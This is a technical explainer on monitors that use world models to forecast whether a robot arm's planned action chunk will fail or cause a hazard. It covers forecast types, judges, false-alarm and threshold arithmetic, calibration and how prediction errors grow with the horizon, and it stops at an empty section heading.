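# Anticipating robot failures with world models and video prediction

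## Judging a predicted future instead of the present scene

Many robot arms now run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Policies fail in ways their builders cannot list in advance, so researchers add a monitor, a separate component that watches the robot at work and can raise an alarm or stop it. Monitors commonly judge the present, using the latest camera images or signals inside the policy. A newer group of monitors uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how the scene will change, usually given the actions the robot plans to take. These monitors judge the predicted future, called the forecast.

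When a robot reaches for a cup, its gripper may come down slightly to one side of the centre. The fingers are still open and nothing has touched the cup, so the camera image looks much like one from a good attempt. Half a second later the fingers close on an edge and the cup slips away. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) presents a monitor for catching such errors before contact, because they become much harder to correct once the gripper has disturbed the object. The commands that will close the fingers already exist before contact, so a world model can predict their outcome while the image still looks normal.

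### The monitoring loop

Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that often lasts about a second. The robot carries out all or the first part of the chunk before the policy receives new camera images, which leaves time to check the chunk.

The monitor reads the cameras and takes the chunk that the policy has just proposed. The world model forecasts the scene that the chunk would produce. A judge, which is the component that decides whether a forecast is acceptable, turns it into a verdict, often a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score stays below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise it stops, backs away or calls a person. With $o_t$ for the camera images at time $t$, $A_t$ for the proposed chunk, $W$ for the world model and $J$ for the judge, one pass of the loop is

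$$\hat{s}_{t+H} = W(o_t, A_t), \qquad r_t = J(\hat{s}_{t+H}), \qquad \text{stop if } r_t \ge \tau.$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches, in control steps or seconds. Developers usually set the threshold $\tau$ on recorded runs (real or simulated executions of a task) that they kept out of training. In ContactGuard, the forecast starts half a second before the gripper closes and ends half a second after. The whole check takes about 22 milliseconds, less than the interval between two commands.

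A forecast is action-conditioned when the world model computes it for a particular sequence of planned actions, called a chunk. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) points out that, from the same starting view, one chunk may rescue a poor approach and another may make it worse. If the forecast ignores the chunk, it is the same in both cases, so both chunks get the same score.

A forecast can provide lead time, the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. "Failure onset" is researchers' term for the earliest moment at which a run has visibly gone wrong. A forecast can show the mistake before this onset, when a monitor that relies on visible mistakes has nothing to detect.

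The drawback is that the world model can be wrong. Many world models build each predicted step on the previous one, so small errors compound as the horizon grows. A forecast can also be plausible but false, such as one showing a cup rising with a gripper that in reality missed it. Such hallucinations are especially troublesome for a monitor because the judge can assess the predicted future correctly and still let the robot continue toward a failure. Whether the extra lead time is worth these errors is the main open question about the approach.

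A common score for monitors is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. Plain accuracy can be high even for a useless monitor when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds in nine runs out of ten, a monitor that never raises an alarm has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, no better than a coin toss. Balanced accuracy does not measure how early the alarm came, so lead time should be reported separately.

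### What a forecast can consist of

Video frames are the easiest form to interpret, because a person can look at them, and so can a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. They take more computing time, since the world model must draw the table and the wall as well as the cup. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) cites an experiment in which choosing one robot action took about four minutes with a video model and 16 seconds with a model that doesn't generate pixels. Those figures come from planning, where the robot compares many possible actions. A monitor that checks a single chunk needs far less time, but the ratio of about fifteen to one gives an idea of how much generating pixels slows prediction.

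A model can instead forecast a latent, a compressed list of numbers that represents an image or scene, which usually takes less computation. ContactGuard reduces three camera images to 384 numbers and predicts only those. Training such a predictor requires recorded runs but no labels. An encoder compresses two images from the same run, and the predictor learns to produce the later latent from the earlier one and the actions in between. However, people can't inspect the predicted latent by eye, and a judge must be trained to interpret it. The compression may also lose details that decide whether a grasp succeeds, such as a centimetre of offset. ReAP addresses this by first training the compression to separate successful from failed runs, then learning to forecast within it. Forecasting latents can still take a lot of computation. *Foresight* (2026), a monitor for long tasks that also forecasts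 latents, lists the computation and delay of large pretrained world models as a key limitation, particularly for tasks that need fast reactions.

A forecast can be turned into text before it is judged. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM to describe what the robot would do, based on predicted latents, so that the model could compare the description with the user's request. Text suits requirements that are hard to write as a formula, such as keeping the gripper out of a cup of water meant for a guest. However, the comparison misses anything the description leaves out.

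A world-action model is a policy that predicts future video and actions within one network, so it can supply its own forecast to judge. *VideoVLA* (2025), for example, outputs an action chunk together with the latents of a clip showing the chunk's expected result. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists four designs, one of which uses video prediction only as an extra task during training and so leaves no forecast to judge.

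For a safety check, the video has to show the predicted outcome of the specific action chunk under review. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) holds the proposed chunk fixed and runs the policy's video branch a second time to produce a coarse picture of its outcome. Together with the judge, this adds 32 milliseconds per decision, and the developer doesn't need a second world model. In the paper's own comparison, the built-in forecaster did slightly better than a separately trained one, with no sign that being part of the policy gave it the same blind spots.

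### Kinds of judge

A VLM can judge without any failed runs from the robot in question, because the developer tells it in writing what to look for. The prompts in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of VLMs on household robot videos, list accidents such as hitting people, spilling liquids and dropping items, and adding a rule takes one more line of text. The VLM does need its evidence as pictures or words. Raw motor commands look nothing like its training data, so Wu and colleagues use a world model to predict what will happen and the VLM only to evaluate it. Their VLM is also far larger than the trained judge in WAtcher, with 11 billion parameters compared with 1.7 million.

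Small classifiers of that kind run fast and need labelled outcomes. How many depends on the ambition. ContactGuard uses roughly 250 labelled grasp attempts per task, WAtcher about 25,000 labelled stretches of motion across many tasks. The labels can be quite crude. *Foresight* learns from one label per run, success or failure. ReAP does too, and spreads the label over time: every moment of a successful run gets a target risk of 0, while moment $t$ of a failed run with $T$ moments gets

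$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1},$$

which climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1. This saves people from marking the failure onset in each recording. It also treats a run that went wrong in its first second exactly like one in which the robot dropped the cup at the very end, so the score is at best a rough clock of approaching trouble.

A third option is a progress score, a number for how close the predicted scene is to the goal. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts video under different action sequences and measures task completion with a reward function learned from crowd-sourced descriptions. A progress score requires a clearly stated goal and examples from which to learn what "closer" means. It is a poor guide to harm, because an arm that knocks over a glass while completing its task still scores well.

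### Monitors that do without a forecast

Monitors that don't predict the future are simpler and often need less computation. *FPC-VLA* (2025) shows a VLM the current image when the gripper is about to change state and asks whether it should close. Other monitors use a classifier to find signs of coming failure in the policy's internal features, or measure the policy's uncertainty, for example by sampling several action chunks and checking how far they disagree. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, watches for inconsistent behaviour and departures from normal task progress, and needs no failed runs for training. A policy can become erratic before anything visible goes wrong, so Wu and colleagues overstate their objection that runtime monitors respond only once the robot has started to fail. But a policy can also be steady, confident and wrong, and then neither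 the current image nor the policy's uncertainty reveals the off-centre grasp. ReAP combines the two approaches, raising an alarm if either its reading of the present image or its forecast crosses a threshold.

### Failure and hazard

A failure is a task not achieved, and a hazard is a harmful physical event, such as a collision or a drop. Either can happen without the other. A gripper that closes on empty air has failed without hurting anything, while a robot that brushes a knife against someone's hand before delivering it as asked has completed its task but created a hazard.

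Studies generally measure either failure or danger. ReAP and *Foresight* learn from task outcomes, and ContactGuard from failed grasps, so their scores measure failure. WAtcher labels physical events recorded during execution: unintended contacts, objects that lose their support, execution errors that lead to such events or break a motion limit, and dangers that depend on what the objects are, such as a sharp tool within 5 centimetres of a model animal. It does not count task failure alone. A high score on one measure therefore does not imply a high score on the other, and a monitor that learned only from failed tasks may have been trained on very few examples of tasks that succeeded but were dangerous.

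### From choosing actions to calling for help

Researchers used predicted video to choose a robot's actions before they used it to reject them. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten robot arms make about 50,000 pushes on objects in bins, using random commands. They then trained a network on this data, without human labels, to predict future camera images from recent images and the planned commands. To set a task, a person clicked on a point of an object and on the place where it should go. The robot sampled 40 command sequences, predicted where each would move the point, kept the ten best, and drew new samples around those. After four rounds, it executed the first command of the best sequence. It took a new image and replanned about every 200 milliseconds.

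The images measured 64 by 64 pixels and the horizon was about 800 milliseconds. On objects absent from the training data, the average distance between the point and its goal fell from 5.1 pixels to 2.5. The best of the simple rules used for comparison reduced it to 3.2. Bad predictions directly caused some failures. In one, the robot misjudged the weight of an empty bottle, and the bottle slid along with the arm when it should have turned.

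Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, extended the method to grasping, cloth and cluttered scenes. They scored predicted frames by a chosen point's distance from its goal, by similarity to a goal image, or with a classifier trained on a few examples of success. They warned against comparing predicted and desired images pixel by pixel, because the arm and its shadow fill so much of the picture that the planner matches the arm's position and ignores the small object it was meant to move. A monitor that judges predicted frames this way risks the same error.

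Monitoring also requires more accurate forecasts than planning does. A planner only ranks options, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the ranking. A monitor compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the same error can cause a false alarm or hide a failure.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, used forecasts to decide when a robot should ask for human help. Their policy and world model work on the same latents, so they can alternate for ten steps, with the policy picking an action and the world model predicting the next latent. The system generates 200 randomly varied futures this way, measures how far the predicted states lie from anything in the human demonstrations, and uses a classifier to estimate whether they lead to failure. The classifier is trained on operator interventions, with the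 moments just before a person took over labeled as failures, so the robot doesn't have to crash to provide training data.

On two real tasks, packing coffee pods and assembling gears, the robot and human together succeeded in 92.5% and 82.9% of runs by the third round of training. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks for help without forecasting, they succeeded in 57.5% and 70.0% with a similar number of interventions. The methods also differ in their labels and in how they estimate risk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forecasting. The successes include runs the person rescued, and each task had a single operator.

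*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to many tasks at once in a system called Sirius-Fleet. One world model serves all the tasks, with a small failure classifier and a novelty test for each, and the novelty test becomes more lenient as the robot needs less help. With people stepping in on request, success exceeded 95% both in simulation and on real robots. The system's agreement with a human supervisor about when to step in ranged from 45% to 99% across five tasks.

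Sirius-Fleet's world model, as the paper describes it, predicts the next latents from past images alone, without the planned action. It forecasts what tends to follow such images, so two different action chunks proposed from the same view would get the same forecast. The 2026 monitors ContactGuard, ReAP and WAtcher all take the planned chunk as an input.

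## Theory: how much warning a forecast can give and what false alarms cost

A warning prevents harm only if the robot can still act on it. Suppose the monitor takes its camera images when the event it has to prevent lies $T_{\text{event}}$ seconds ahead. The world model and the judge need $T_{\text{compute}}$ seconds to reach a verdict, and the arm needs $T_{\text{stop}}$ seconds to come to rest. The usable margin is

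$$M = T_{\text{event}} - T_{\text{compute}} - T_{\text{stop}}.$$

If $M$ is negative, the alarm comes too late, however accurate the forecast.

Suppose a forecast starts 0.5 seconds before a grasp and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop (an assumed figure). A latent monitor that takes 22 milliseconds, as Zheng and colleagues measured for ContactGuard, leaves a margin of 0.5 − 0.022 − 0.1 = 0.378 seconds. With a judge that takes 2 seconds (an illustrative figure for a large VLM), the margin is 0.5 − 2 − 0.1 = −1.6 seconds, and the result arrives 1.5 seconds after the fingers close. A monitor can be much slower than ContactGuard and still be in time. Feature extraction in *Foresight* takes 183 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, which would leave about 0.22 seconds before the same grasp.

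A forecast's horizon can be longer than the warning it gives. ContactGuard forecasts past the moment the robot's fingers close, because a slip or a miss is visible only then. But the robot has to stop before they close, so this part of the forecast adds evidence without giving the robot more time to react. Periodic checks can shorten the warning by up to one full interval, because an event may come within the forecast horizon just after a check. The action chunk also sets a limit, because there are no planned actions after its last command and the world model has to predict the policy's actions as well.

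If the model that checks for failures is slow, the robot could wait for each result before moving. Waiting 2 seconds before every one-second chunk makes the task take three times as long. It also works only if the scene stays still during the wait, which is a safe assumption for a cup on a table but may not be for a person's hand.

### What a forecast can add

A forecast contains no fresh measurement. The world model calculates it from images and planned actions that the monitor already has. Information theory makes this exact in the data-processing inequality. With $Y$ for the outcome, $\hat{s}$ for the forecast, $o_t$ for the images and $A_t$ for the planned chunk,

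$$I(Y; \hat{s}) \le I(Y; o_t, A_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Calculation can lose information about how this grasp will end, but it can't create any. A direct classifier, which goes straight from images and planned actions to a risk score, could therefore in principle match any forecast-based monitor, given enough labelled examples and a large enough network.

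In practice labels are scarce, but a world model can learn how scenes change without them. The judge then only has to learn what a failed grasp looks like, while a direct classifier has to learn from the same few labels how an approach leads to a failed grasp. If forecasts help, it must be because of the dynamics the world model has learned.

Zheng and colleagues gave a linear classifier either the predicted latent or the current latent together with the planned actions, using the same image encoder and labels for both. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Using the predicted latent raised the AUC from 0.833 to 0.930 for grasping pencils and from 0.875 to 0.960 for cups. For boxes and towels the gain was below 0.01, which is negligible with 50 test attempts per task. Larger networks didn't fix the classifier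 that used the current latent and planned actions, and usually made it worse. That fits the argument, since a larger network can represent the dynamics but can't learn them from about 250 labelled attempts.

The advantage doesn't require extra recordings. Liu and colleagues trained one variant of ReAP's predictor to output only the future risk, which effectively makes it a direct classifier. It scored 0.642 on a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit to later alarms. When they also trained it to predict the future latent, using the same runs, the score rose to 0.683. Each run has only one success-or-failure label, but nearly every moment in it supplies a future latent of 256 numbers to predict, which gives the predictor far more to learn from.

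*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) compared direct predictors with forecast-then-judge predictors on two simulated systems, a racing car that has to stay on the track and a cart that balances a pole. The forecast-based predictors got worse faster as the horizon grew. The researchers had expected the opposite, that forecasts would do better at long horizons, because a direct predictor never learns how the system moves. They suggest this happened because learning dynamics that stay coherent over many steps is still an unsolved problem.

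Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, returned to the question with newer world models and a physical system, the Donkey Car, a small camera-driven car that has to stay in its lane. This time they concluded that forecasting works better, but their results support a narrower claim. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of safe cases the predictor finds with the share of its safe predictions that are correct. The forecaster in the right-hand column compresses images into discrete codes and predicts them with a transformer.

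| System and horizons (steps) | Best direct predictor at each horizon | Transformer forecaster with discrete codes |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car: 60, 120, 180 | 88.0, 80.9, 75.1 | 94.6, 89.4, 79.0 |
| Cart pole: 10, 20, 30 | 99.7, 94.5, 95.2 | 98.7, 93.8, 88.2 |
| Donkey Car: 30, 60, 90 | 89.0, 83.7, 77.2 | 88.2, 83.7, 77.2 |

The transformer forecaster leads clearly only on the racing car. A simpler recurrent forecaster reached 99.1 on the cart pole at 20 steps, well above the direct predictors, but fell behind them on the racing car. So the choice of architecture seems to matter at least as much as the choice to forecast. Even on the racing car, the transformer forecaster misclassified 36% of unsafe cases as safe at 180 steps.

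None of these studies varies the number of labels, so they don't test whether forecasting helps most when labels are scarce. A proper test would train one world model on a large pool of unlabelled runs. It would then give a forecast-based judge and a direct classifier the same encoder, images, planned actions and labelled attempts, increasing the number of attempts from 50 to 250, 1,000 and 5,000. If the advantage comes from learned dynamics, the gap should be widest at 50 labels and shrink as labels are added. The test also needs a monitor that starts from the world model's trained weights but outputs a risk score directly. If this monitor does as well as the forecast-based judge, the benefit came from training on robot recordings, and producing a forecast at run time added nothing.

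### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every chunk has many chances to interrupt a good run. If each check raises a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in $n$ checks is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A 1% false-alarm rate at each of 50 checks gives $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$, so about 40% of good runs are interrupted at least once. This share rises with task length. Successful runs on the household benchmark in *Foresight* average 427 calls to the policy, and checking at each call with the same 1% rate would interrupt nearly 99% of them. To interrupt only 5% of good runs over 50 checks, the false-alarm rate per check must be about 0.1% or lower.

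Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive ones cover nearly the same scene. A reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. This clustering usually brings the share of runs with a false alarm below 40%, but not always. If every false alarm fell in a different run, the share would be the sum of the individual rates, 50%. Developers sometimes require two alarms in a row before the robot stops, which removes isolated false alarms but shortens the usable margin by one check interval.

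### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the judge outputs a probability $p$ that a hazard will follow. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a needless stop and $C_M$ the cost of a missed hazard. Stopping is the cheaper choice on average when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed hazard is as bad as 200 needless stops, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A default threshold of 50% would be about 100 times too high. The 1/201 threshold is correct only if stopping always prevents the hazard and a justified stop does no harm. If stopping works only half the time, the threshold roughly doubles.

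When hazards are rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a hazard occurs in one run out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of hazards while interrupting 5% of safe runs, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. Over 10,000 runs, it would catch nine of the ten hazards and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a missed hazard costs compared with a needless stop. If it costs 200 times as much, the ten hazards would cost 2,000 units without a monitor, where one unit is the cost of a needless stop. With the monitor, the total is 700 units, made up of 200 for the one hazard it misses and 500 for the false alarms. If a missed hazard costs only 50 units, the total is 500 without the monitor and 550 with it, so the operator is better off switching it off. The two options break even when a missed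 hazard costs about 55 units.

Researchers rarely set thresholds this way. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the share of failures caught minus the share of good attempts interrupted, which is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. *Foresight* uses balanced accuracy to choose its tolerated false-alarm rate, and for its household tasks the result was 20% of successful runs. This criterion has a cost ratio built into it. With $\pi$ for the share of runs that end in a hazard, it minimises expected cost only if

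$$\pi\, C_M = (1-\pi)\, C_F.$$

A miss then counts the same as a false alarm when half of all attempts fail, but as much as 999 false alarms when one run in 1,000 is hazardous. Either ratio could be right for some robot, but nobody has chosen it, because it follows from the failure rate.

### Calibrated safety chances from images

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 2% of the moments to which the judge assigns a 2% risk should end badly. The raw outputs of neural networks usually aren't calibrated. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues found the common pattern of networks assigning too high a probability to whichever answer they chose.

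Their remedy first uses held-out data to correct the raw scores, for instance with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies. They then measure how far the corrected scores can still be off. They divide a further set of cases into bins of equal size and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they record the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that were safe. The bin's error bound is the value that 95% of these gaps do not exceed. Each new prediction gets the bound of its bin, so the output is an interval such as 80% plus or minus 9 points.

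On test data, the bounds held in 97.7% of cases for the racing car and 95.9% for the cart pole, against a target of 95%. Their average size was 0.092 and 0.041, respectively. An operator can use an interval of that size to decide whether a car is more likely than not to leave the track, but it is far too coarse for a rare hazard, where the cost rule may put the threshold at 0.5%. Forecast-based predictors also had much wider intervals at long horizons. In one series for the racing car, the average width grew from 0.03 at 20 steps to 0.41 at 200, while the comparable direct predictor's average width never exceeded 0.025.

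The bound applies to the average over a bin, so a single prediction in that bin can be off by much more. Calibration also depends on how common unsafe cases are. Mao and colleagues resampled their training and test data so that half the cases were unsafe. A probability calibrated on such a mix needs correcting before use on a robot that rarely encounters danger. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, a predicted risk of 50% on the balanced mix corresponds to 0.1% in deployment, and 90% corresponds to 0.9%.

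In the 2025 study by Mao and colleagues, predicted frequencies matched observed ones much less closely for a physical car than in simulation. For the transformer forecaster at the longest horizon, the average gap between the two after correction was 0.0002 for the simulated racing car, 0.011 for the simulated cart pole and 0.146 for the physical Donkey Car.

They also found that a judge can fail because forecasts look different from camera images. Their racing-car judge misclassified 0.4% of unsafe cases as safe on normal images, but 53% on badly distorted forecasts. They reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the judge to each incoming image. The method makes several altered copies of the image and adjusts the network towards giving the same confident answer for all of them, so it needs no new labels.

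### Limiting false alarms per run

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold without treating the monitor's scores as probabilities. It controls only the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises any alarm, and it needs no failed runs. For example, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) builds its thresholds from successful runs alone.

The simplest version uses one constant threshold. The developer sets aside successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, feeds each of them through it, and records the risk score at every check. Only the highest score in each run matters, because a single crossing is enough for an alarm. With $n$ such runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

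$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For 50 runs and a rate of 5%, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The maximum of a new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the new run exceeds it 3.9% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind, set at the 90% point of the maxima.

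By the same arithmetic, a 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, a 1% limit at least 99, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. With fewer runs, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no finite threshold guarantees the limit.

A constant threshold wastes sensitivity, because risk scores in good runs rise and fall with the phase of the task. If they normally peak during contact, the threshold has to clear that peak and is then too high for the approach. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore also derives a tighter limit that varies over time, called a band. The developer splits the successful runs into two groups. The first group supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a measure of spread $\sigma_t$. For each run $i$ in the second group, with scores $s_t^{(i)}$, the developer finds the largest upward departure from that average, in units of the spread:

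$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Ranking the $R_i$ as before gives a cut-off $\hat{q}$, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new run's score crosses

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t.$$

Using separate runs for the average and the cut-off matters because runs that helped set the average lie closer to it than a new run would. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) keeps the two groups apart for this reason. The appendix of *Foresight* describes setting both on the same runs, which weakens the exact guarantee. ReAP splits its runs, but on two of its real tasks this left only about 14 for the cut-off, too few for a 5% limit. Liu and colleagues state that their band has no guarantee for finite samples.

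### What the guarantee covers

*SAFE* (2025), a failure detector that uses a policy's internal features, gives the usual guarantee that the probability of any alarm during a successful run is at most $\alpha$. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could be shuffled without changing their joint statistics. New lighting, unfamiliar objects or an updated policy can each violate this condition. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 50 calibration runs and a 5% limit, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 8%.

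The guarantee doesn't cover the share of failures caught, because the calculation leaves out failed runs. A monitor that outputs random numbers can meet a 5% limit while catching about 5% of failures. The guarantee also doesn't make an alarm 95% likely to be right. In the rare-hazard example above, the monitor met a 5% limit, but more than 98% of its alarms were false. *SAFE* and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a later work on predicting a policy's chance of success, both describe a crossing as a failure declared with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is right.

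Some developers use a pointwise band, which sets a separate threshold for each moment at the level that 95% of successful runs stay below at that time. Each moment then has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over the run, as it does with repeated checks. A whole-run band avoids this by ranking runs by their largest departure.

Liu and colleagues compared pointwise thresholds with a whole-run band on the part of ReAP that judges the present image, so the difference reflects calibration alone. With OpenVLA, an openly available policy, the first alarm in failed runs came on average 15% of the way through with pointwise thresholds and 45% with the whole-run band, counting missed failures as 100%. Balanced accuracy was 0.618 with pointwise thresholds and 0.744 with the band. With a second policy, the alarms came at 32% and 47%, and balanced accuracy was 0.790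 and 0.838. Pointwise thresholds may give earlier alarms largely because they raise alarms more readily. A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run is useless but has a perfect detection time, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out.

Adding a forecast to an existing monitor can also increase false alarms. If either of two monitors can stop the robot and each has a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the limit for the pair is $2\alpha$, whether or not their errors are related. In one test by Liu and colleagues with $\alpha$ at 15%, ReAP's check of the current image interrupted 14 of 75 successful runs, its forecast interrupted 13, and together they interrupted 21, or 28%. A developer who wants a limit of 15% for the pair could start by giving each monitor 7.5%, but this raises both thresholds and may delay the alarms that the forecast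 was meant to bring forward.

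## Theory: how prediction errors grow with the horizon

The warning times in the previous section assume that the forecast is correct. A longer horizon would give more warning, but small errors would have more steps in which to add up or multiply.

### The error-growth bound

Take a robot that carries out a fixed sequence of commands. Let $E_k$ be the distance between the predicted scene and the true scene after $k$ steps. Write $e$ for the largest error the model makes in a single step, and $L$ for the factor by which the dynamics stretch an existing error: two scenes a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the same command. In each step the old error stretches and the model adds a new one, so

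$$E_k \le L\,E_{k-1} + e.$$

If the forecast starts from the correct state, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two, and in general

$$E_k \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The sum is $ke$ when $L = 1$ and never exceeds $e/(1-L)$ when $L$ is below 1. The table shows the bound for a model that is off by at most 1 mm per step.

| Stretch factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | Share of the 30-step bound due to the first step |
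|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.6 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 30 mm | 1 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 164 mm | 16 mm |

At 30 steps a second, the rate ContactGuard uses, a stretch of 10% per step multiplies an existing error by 17 every second. This includes errors in the starting state. If the cameras misplace the cup by 1 mm, even a perfect model with $L = 1.1$ could be 17 mm off a second later.

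Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version that also covers random outcomes. Here $L$ can be the smaller of the stretch factors of the real dynamics and the learned model. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. In other cases it can be much too high, because errors in different directions partly cancel. With $L = 1$ and independent errors of 1 mm per step in random directions, the typical error after 30 steps is about 5.5 mm, compared with a bound of 30 mm.

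When $L$ exceeds 1, early mistakes matter most, as the last column shows. *TriTD* (2026) presents a method for generating long videos in chunks and derives the same kind of weighting, in which errors in early chunks count for more because they propagate longer. Halving the single-step error $e$ halves the bound at any given horizon, but with $L = 1.1$ it only delays the point where the bound reaches 16 mm from step 10 to step 15. The bound in *Cycle-World* (2026), a method for reducing drift in video world models, has the same form. The method lowers the error added at each step but doesn't change the growth factor.

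Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how far real networks follow this pattern. They trained one-step models on simple simulated systems in which they could control whether a disturbance died out or grew. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it diverged too fast to plot. The choice of network and training details mattered less than the system itself. A developer therefore can't determine a safe horizon from the model's one-step accuracy, because that horizon depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

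### Why contact is the bad case

While an arm moves through free space, its motor controllers keep pulling it towards the commanded position, so errors in its position tend to shrink. Contact can make them grow sharply. Suppose the gripper opens to 80 mm and the cup is 70 mm wide, which leaves 5 mm on each side. In one attempt a finger just clears the rim. In another, the gripper is 1 mm to the side, and the finger lands on the rim and pushes the cup 100 mm away. The stretch factor is about 100, which makes any error bound too loose to be useful. If the edge is perfectly sharp, no finite $L$ exists, and the assumption behind the theorem fails.

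Asadi and colleagues found benefits in limiting the stretch factor $L$ of a learned model. At contact, however, lowering $L$ raises the error $e$. If two nearly identical approaches actually end 100 mm apart but a smooth model predicts endings 1 mm apart, at least one prediction must be wrong by about 50 mm or more.

Contact can also remove errors. When the fingers close well inside the rim, they push an off-centre cup towards the middle, so approaches that began 3 mm apart can finish in nearly the same place. A forecast is accurate enough for the judge if it correctly shows a hold or a miss. With a position error of at most 10 mm, a forecast in which the finger clears the rim by 12 mm gives the right outcome, but one in which it clears the rim by 3 mm may not. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for borderline grasps, where a monitor would be most useful.

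### Several possible futures

Some errors are present even at the first step. A badly held cup may slip to the left or to the right, depending on details too small for the cameras. Suppose it ends up 50 mm to either side with equal probability. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the position $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-50)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+50)^2 = x^2 + 2500,$$

which is $x = 0$. The forecast puts the cup in the middle, between the fingers. This outcome never happens, and it looks like a good grasp.

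Many video models avoid averaging by drawing one possible future at random, which may be the wrong one. If an action chunk fails 30% of the time, one draw from an accurate model shows success 70% of the time. Five independent draws all show success only 17% of the time, but they take up to five times the computation. The theorem by Asadi and colleagues doesn't remove this problem, because its error measure compares whole distributions of outcomes. A model that gives the two slips their correct odds has zero error by that measure, even though any one draw shows the wrong side half the time.

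A model can also average over actions. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found cases in which its prediction barely depended on the planned command. The video looked plausible but showed what usually happens in such a scene. To detect this, they shuffle the commands among examples and count the actions as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10%. Such a model is hardly more useful to a monitor than one that never receives the action chunk.

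### Plans that the policy will revise

A policy may propose 30 commands, execute ten and then replan from new images. After the tenth command, the forecast shows the results of actions the robot may never take. Suppose each revised command moves the gripper another 2 mm away from the old plan. With $L = 1$ and a model error of 1 mm per step, the error bound after 30 steps is $10 \times 1 + 20 \times 3 = 70$ mm, compared with 30 mm for an unchanged plan.

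This can cause a false alarm even when the world model is perfect. The forecast correctly shows that an uncorrected approach would miss the cup, but the policy was about to correct it. The forecast can also overlook a failure if the policy later replaces a harmless plan with a worse one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the revision. When Liu and colleagues gave ReAP's predictor a chunk from another run of the same task, a larger change than most revisions, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. Zheng and colleagues tested a smaller change on ContactGuard by moving the planned commands forward by five steps (a sixth of a second), and the predicted failure probability typically changed by 0.05 or less. Substituting a chunk from a failed attempt raised that probability in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. Small changes in timing therefore seem tolerable, at least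 for grasps, but a new plan needs a new forecast.

### Training on the model's own predictions

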